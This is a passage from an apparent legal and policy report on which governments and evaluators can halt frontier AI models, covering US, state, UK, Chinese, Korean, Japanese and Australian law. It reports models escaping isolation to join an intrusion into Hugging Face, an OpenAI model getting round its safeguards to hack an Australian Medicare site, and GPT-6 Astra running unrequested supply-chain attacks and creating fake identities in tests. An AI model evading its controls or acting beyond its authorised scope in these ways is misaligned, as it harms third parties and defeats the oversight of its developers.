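A developer's best argument against an order to stop training or a purely domestic release is likely to be that the President has no legal authority to issue it. Even in a crisis, the President needs a basis in statute or the Constitution. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

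If the government cites a statute, courts now interpret it more independently than they used to. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Halting frontier AI development would surely be such a decision. In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency economic powers law does not authorise tariffs, and three justices in the majority relied partly on this doctrine.

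The government could reply that Congress deliberately gave the President broad discretion over foreign threats, and that *Loper Bright* itself allows Congress to delegate decisions to officials. It could add that the emergency law expressly mentions prohibiting transactions but does not mention tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh has also argued that the major questions doctrine does not normally apply to national security and foreign policy. The ruling against Anthropic in Washington also helps the government. According to Steptoe, the court resolved ambiguities in the supply-chain statute in the government's favour on national security grounds. That approach is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, and it is more persuasive for the Pentagon's choice of suppliers than for a ban on selling a product to the public.

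### Limited review of export decisions

Export orders are the hardest to challenge because they are exempt from ordinary judicial review, an obstacle Legion LegalTech faced in its suit over Fable 5. A developer can still claim, as Legion did, that officials exceeded their powers, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed. Even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims rejected one of this type.

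The government would defend this limit by arguing that controlled technology can leave the country during a lawsuit, and that judges are poorly placed to assess secret intelligence. Those are good reasons to let an order take effect at once, but weaker reasons to deny any later review of the evidence, since a judge can read classified material in private. Developers could also still bring constitutional claims, because courts allow them unless a statute very clearly bars them. A developer that received an export letter could therefore still demand a prompt hearing, even if the judge could not decide whether the letter was wise.

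## What can US states order today?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, though Congress has not. All three make large developers publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but none gives an official or a judge a new power to halt a model's training or release. Two earlier bills would have created such a power, but California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor agreed to sign the other only after the legislature promised to rewrite it.

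### Three similar statutes

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in two stages.

The three acts share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single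 incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for these risks, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages internal use. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The acts differ mainly in how they check and enforce these duties.

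| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
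| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power in the act to halt training or release | None | None | None |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes of New York's penalties "modest". Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a model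 above the computing threshold and hide an incident without risking a fine under the acts.

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither state's act lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) after a hearing.

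Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit should expose a developer that ignores its own framework. But an auditor could find a developer with a weak framework fully compliant, because the act sets no maximum level of risk.

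### Would the states have heard about the July attack?

The reporting duties cover only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is other harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to provoke such deception.

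The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. A state could argue that the models subverted OpenAI's controls when they escaped their isolation, and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a flaw in a network differs from deceiving the developer. Both readings are reasonable, and that ambiguity is a weakness in a law meant to warn officials about this kind of event.

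Earlier versions of these laws covered more kinds of incident. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. National Law Review describes a version of New York's bill that covered the escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. The July attack would have fitted that list much more easily. Incident reports are also exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will learn about them mainly from anonymised annual summaries. California must produce its first summary by 1 January 2027.

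### The bills that could have stopped a model

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model they controlled. It also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of such a model.

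SB 1047 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

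Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Opponents argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights, because they might be liable for what others did with altered copies. Supporters answered that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and that leading companies had already voluntarily promised similar safety tests.

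Newsom's point about smaller models was a fair criticism of the threshold and a reason to cover more models, but he later signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold. SB 53 was easier to accept because it required much less. It relied on transparency and did not prescribe any particular safety standard, according to an early analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according to a later Assembly analysis. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor.

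New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing the whole text with one close to California's law.

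Hochul had a point, since the bill did not say which tests would show that a risk was unreasonable, and a developer might have found out only in court. But judges routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors and manufacturers, and the legislature could have let a regulator define the tests. The amended act gives the new office in the Department of Financial Services power to make rules. The office can use that power to require more reporting, but it would struggle to justify a ban on releasing dangerous models because the legislature deleted such a ban.

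### A safety plan as an enforceable promise

The statutes can still restrain developers, because each requires a developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to keep a model off the market until certain safeguards are in place, releasing the model before then breaks the law. The state does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or that any customer relied on the promise, as it might in a consumer protection case. The requirement also covers promises about internal use.

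The developer writes the promises, though, and can change them. It has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. This seems to let the developer act on a new version before the public sees it, although a state could argue that only the published version counts. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been part of the framework that California requires, the state could have fined the company for breaking the pledge, but not for openly withdrawing it, as it did a month after SB 53 took effect.

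An early complaint under SB 53 shows how much depends on the wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

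OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the report released with the model. OpenAI's tests found no such autonomy, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this and relying on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

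OpenAI's admission that its framework was ambiguous doesn't settle whether it complied. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failure to follow a framework, so a sincere misreading would at most reduce the penalty. A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and vague drafting makes that harder. Even if OpenAI had lost, SB 53's penalty section would not have let the judge order the model withdrawn.

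### A possible route to an injunction

California's attorney general might get a court order suspending a model by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately left this remedy out, since SB 53 expressly allows injunctions for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation but not for a developer's breach of its own safety framework. The state has the stronger argument, because the act says it does not limit remedies under existing law. A judge could then order the developer to suspend the model until it added the safeguards its framework promised.

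New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which lets a court order a business to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct. Conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated. The RAISE Act preserves other remedies, so a serious breach of a framework might be grounds for such an order.

Either route would in practice give a state a stop order, but only against a developer that had broken its own promises or another of the acts' rules. A state could use neither against a developer that promised little and reported honestly. California has since considered going further. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, days after signing two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, Newsom issued an order that contemplates a government-verified "kill switch".

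### The federal challenge

President Trump wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department set it up in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them, and called for a federal statute to override state AI laws.

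The order does not cancel any state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law pre-empts (overrides) state law only if it comes from Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The voluntary testing framework under Trump's June 2026 order does not pre-empt state law either. SB 53 is also designed to avoid conflict with federal requirements. It does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it allows the state to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

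The task force can argue that state laws interfere with trade between states. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. Free speech may be a more serious challenge to these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that making it publish an assessment of catastrophic risk also forces it to state an opinion. The state could reply that it is asking for facts about a product's safety, which governments have long required from sellers.

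Congress could remove the doubt but has not agreed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. An attempt to add pre-emption to that year's defence act also failed.

Supporters of pre-emption say companies cannot follow dozens of different rules. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures. The supporters' argument works better against AI laws in general than against the three frontier statutes, which are so alike that one framework could largely satisfy them all. Wiener has proposed SB 53 as the national standard. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

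The December order did not deter the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026), and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. A federal statute could still override all three states' laws. If it did not replace them, developers could again abandon their safety plans without breaking any US law written for frontier models.

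## What can the United Kingdom, China and other countries order?

Officials in China can refuse a developer permission to launch a model, a power that officials in California, New York and Illinois lack. A company in China must pass a government review before it offers most chatbots to the public, and it may have to suspend the service if it later breaks the rules. South Korea can order a developer to stop breaching its AI law, but the fine for disobeying is very small. Britain, Japan and Australia have no statute that lets anyone halt a frontier model because it is dangerous.

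| Country | Main law on AI | Strongest order under it | Does it cover a model used only in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None for frontier models | None | No |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Refusal of clearance, suspension of the service | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Order to stop or correct a breach | Probably not |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None, only guidance and advice | Only through guidance |
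| Australia | None | None | No |

### Britain's promised bill

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. But the communications, privacy and equality regulators cannot refuse a new AI product or require prior approval. UK AISI, the government's testing body, depends on developers' consent to test their models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary committee that very few rules apply to developing, hosting or selling AI.

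The Labour Party promised to change this in its 2024 manifesto, which committed it to binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would soon consult on proposals. More than a year later, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* criticised the government for never starting the consultation. In a written answer of January 2026, the government declined to give a timetable. By July 2026, a minister was referring the House of Lords to UK AISI's work and a bill on regulation for growth.

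The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, updated Parliament on 7 September, after the summer's intrusions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but no frontier AI bill. He said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the intrusions. No British law requires frontier developers to adopt those practices, and if he is right, there is a good case for making them compulsory.

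A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those with unacceptable risks. The committee suggested that high-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The proposed regulator could also withdraw risky systems from the market (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*). The privacy regulator was less convinced, and told the committee that it did not consider the problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports. That may be true of privacy, but it does not help with a model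 that is dangerous for other reasons.

A second committee made a more specific proposal in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could therefore act during training, which the European Commission may be unable to do. But the committee acknowledges that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States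 or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep such a developer's model off the British market, but could stop its training only if the developer trained it in Britain or chose to cooperate.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded on 30 November with four principles, beginning with human control "at every level" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wants other governments to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). An international agreement could cover developers that British law cannot, but it would still need national laws to bind companies.

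One backbench bill would go much further and ban superintelligent AI. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, presented it on 8 September. The draft text, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines superintelligent AI as a system whose ability to overcome or bypass human authorities, such as the government and the armed forces, could seriously damage national security. This definition covers many kinds of danger, but officials would have to judge a system's ability to harm the state before it had caused any harm. The government said that a ban was not the right approach but that it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

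### Data centres and company takeovers

The government has sought some of those measures through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in the autumn. The bill would put data centres under cybersecurity regulation by Ofcom. It would cover those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs one only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would also let ministers give binding directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. A minister might be able to use such a direction against a British data centre that was running a rogue model.

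Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed giving the government a clear power to order an emergency shutdown, which he argued it lacked. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop its development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). That objection is reasonable for a model running in California but does not apply to one running in a British data centre.

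By October the government was more open to using the bill. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to deal with AI that escapes human oversight and to improve the reporting of near misses. A government amendment of 19 October would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), but inspection alone would not stop a model from being trained or released.

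The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets UK ministers block a deal, unwind it or impose conditions on it if it creates a national security risk. The Act applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset, and assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets. In 17 sensitive fields, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company. The first deal ministers blocked, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. Ministers could probably treat the sale or licensing of a model's weights the same way.

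The Act gives ministers little power unless there is a deal. Suppose a London company is training a model that could take over power stations. Ministers could stop a foreign rival from buying the company or licensing the weights. They could not use the Act to stop the company from training the model, running it in-house or selling it to a hospital in a way that posed no added security risk. Even when there is a deal, an order must address the danger created by the change of control, and this model would be just as dangerous under its original owners. Narayan has hinted at a law to prevent the sale of significant AI companies abroad, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Such a law would protect British ownership but would not let ministers stop a British company from training or using a dangerous model.

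### China's review before launch

China comes closest to requiring prior approval for generative AI. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own model or hires someone to do so. It then sends the results, its test questions and details of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials test the model themselves and pass the application to the national office. The process can take months. An app built on a model that has already passed this review usually needs only a simpler local registration.

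The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with the promotion of terrorism and violence. The others cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it should answer.

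These are mainly tests of what a chatbot tells the public, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass them. The 2024 version of the requirements told companies to watch for long-term dangers, including models deceiving people, copying themselves or helping users make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these. A government framework of September 2025 discusses loss of human control in more detail, but it is voluntary.

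The Interim Measures let officials require a company to explain the training data and algorithms of a service already on the market. If the company breaks the rules, officials can order it to make corrections, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. The CAC, China's internet regulator, can have access to a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. A company can challenge a decision in court, but it is unlikely to win against the regulator because the judges answer to the Communist Party.

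The CAC publishes the services it has cleared but not those it has turned down, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. It had cleared 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Removals are easier to find. Apple took more than 100 AI apps off its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect. In 2024 local officials in Chongqing warned a small company that had offered ChatGPT without an assessment and ordered it to stop. The CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. That figure includes small apps and agents, many involved in things like face-swapping and fake content, so it is weak evidence of how often China stops a leading model.

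The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Measures therefore don't require a developer to get clearance before training a model and running it in-house, however dangerous it is. Separate research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, require an institution's ethics committee to approve certain AI research before it begins. Outside experts must repeat the review for systems that can sway public opinion and for highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. A committee can refuse or halt a project, but it usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so it is less independent than a regulator.

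Amendments in force since January 2026 added the first mention of AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. They commit the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision but do not create a procedure for approving or stopping a model. They also raise the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and extend sanctions to more foreign attacks on Chinese networks. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Like the 2023 Measures, they concern a service's effect on its users. A draft published in December 2025 required companies to intervene when users became emotionally dependent or suicidal, and to carry out a security assessment when they launched such a service or reached a million registered users.

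The formal rules probably understate what the Chinese government can do. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start, after its founder had criticised them. A Chinese developer told privately to halt a training run would probably comply even if no article of the Measures clearly applied. But officials would have to know about the danger, and their review is designed to find other problems.

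### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same number as in the American state laws, and that also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users or the Korean market, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea.

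The ministry can demand documents and send officials to investigate if it suspects a breach. If it finds one, it can order the company to stop or correct the breach. If a developer released a model above the threshold without assessing its hacking abilities, the ministry could argue that the breach continues while the model is on sale without that assessment, and order the company to suspend the model. As with the European Commission's interim measures, the ministry might have no breach to act on if the developer had followed the rules.

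A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. This is too small to matter to a large developer, though it might obey to protect its reputation in Korea. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death. The Act defines AI developers as those who develop AI and provide it to others, so it probably doesn't cover a company that keeps a model for its own use. If the company later releases the model, the duty to manage risk throughout a system's life might let the ministry examine how it was trained.

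Japan relies on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, tells companies to try to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance or advice, but the Act contains no penalties and no power to suspend a service. In January 2026 officials asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and the minister responsible said other legal measures were possible if the company did not improve. Companies in Japan often follow this kind of guidance because they expect to deal with the same officials again, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers would have less reason to comply.

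### Australia and the Medicare portal

In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The government said it knew of no personal medical records being accessed and had found no wider compromise (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*). A parliamentary hearing in October examined OpenAI's access to the website, which belongs to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

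Australia's Parliament can summon witnesses, demand documents and punish people who refuse. But it can fine a company at most A$25,000, and in practice it cannot force an executive in California to attend. A parliamentary committee also cannot order a developer to stop training. A hearing can put facts on the public record and give the government a reason to act, but the government would need to use a power in another law. In December 2025, the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws, after earlier proposing mandatory rules for high-risk AI.

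Hacking an Australian computer from abroad can be a crime under Australian law. As in the United States, the basic offence requires intent, which is hard to prove after an accidental intrusion. Prosecutors could argue that the company's culture had encouraged or tolerated such intrusions, and would have a better chance if the company had ignored earlier warnings. A conviction would usually bring a fine, which would not in itself stop the company from training the model further.

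Australia's Privacy Act allows penalties of at least A$50 million for serious breaches by companies, and the privacy regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal information. These powers are a weak basis for action here if the model was given only statistics. The country's critical infrastructure law lets the government give emergency directions to operators of, for example, hospitals or data centres after a serious cyberattack. The government could order an Australian operator to disconnect its systems from the attacker, but the law was not designed to let ministers control a training run in another country.

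The Australian government could also stop buying OpenAI's products, or ban them from official devices as it did with DeepSeek's in February 2025. Its most forceful option would be sanctions, which it can impose on anyone who has caused or contributed to a significant cyber incident. It first did so in January 2024, against a Russian man over the theft of health insurance records. Sanctions on OpenAI would make it a crime for Australians to pay the company, which would in effect end its business there. A government is very unlikely to do this to a major American company over an apparently accidental intrusion that is not known to have exposed patient records.

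Even a binding order may achieve little if the company is abroad and has few interests in Australia. In 2021 the privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. Clearview appealed but dropped the appeal in 2023. A year later the regulator said it would spend no more resources on the case, although it had not confirmed that Clearview had complied. OpenAI has more to lose in Australia because it has customers there, but the training that led to the Medicare intrusion did not depend on those customers.

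## What power do safety evaluators have?

Most stop orders require evidence of what a model can do, and much of that evidence comes from a few specialist AI testing organisations. These include UK AISI and CAISI, which are the British and American governments' testing bodies, and METR and Apollo Research, which are private. None of the four can block a model's training or release, and developers can lawfully ignore their findings.

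### How evaluators get access

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). When the government created it in 2023, ministers said it would not be a regulator, and Parliament has given it no powers since. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its cybersecurity tests deliberately allow open internet access and switch off some safety filters, to learn what malicious users could do with the models.

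CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor signed them with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, and in 2025 it downloaded and tested several DeepSeek models. Its work has led to "concrete improvements" in OpenAI's systems, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

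CAISI is closer to real power than the other three because it assesses models for the Commerce Department, which ordered the Fable 5 shutdown. But the Commerce Secretary makes such decisions and can disregard CAISI's view.

METR, a nonprofit, negotiates access with each developer. It accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has run several studies with OpenAI.

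| Evaluator | Basis of access | What it may examine | Who controls publication | Must the developer wait for a finding or act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreement | Models before release, sometimes with filters off | UK AISI, which holds back sensitive details | No |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreement, under some government pressure | Models before and after release | The US government | No, unless another authority issues an order |
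| METR | Agreement with each developer | From records of one training run (OpenAI) to nearly what an employee sees (Anthropic) | METR, subject to redactions | No |
| Apollo Research | Agreement with each developer | At OpenAI, agreed models, periods and questions | Apollo, though OpenAI can have evidence redacted | No |

Developers have more say over evaluators than evaluators have over them. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but no matching rule makes the developer hold back the model until it has fixed the flaw.

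### What developers did after bad results

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested a version of it in a simulated network with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off and recorded whether it attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. UK AISI published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

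OpenAI knew about this kind of behaviour when it released the model. The system card, a technical report published the same day, described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement omitted these findings. The announcement instead gave the result of OpenAI's own test, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The two tests ranked the models in opposite order and may have measured different things, but anyone who read only the announcement would have got too favourable a view of Astra.

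There is no public sign that UK AISI's finding delayed or restricted the release. OpenAI had already slowed Astra in August, but it attributed the model's "critical" cyber rating to its own investigation. The company did strengthen its safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and the outside tests may have influenced that work. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

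In May, METR openly disagreed with a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took later changes into account and reached the same verdict.

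METR's review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February. Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month after METR criticized its reasoning. It was free to do so because METR had not shown that any model was dangerous. But a regulator that received such a review might have asked Anthropic for a better argument before the next release.

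The third case is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate, initially for two days but eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Three people could not read that much material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI had already paused some training before their report came out. After its second pause, it resumed training although the investigators had not verified its repairs.

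### Evaluators inside the companies

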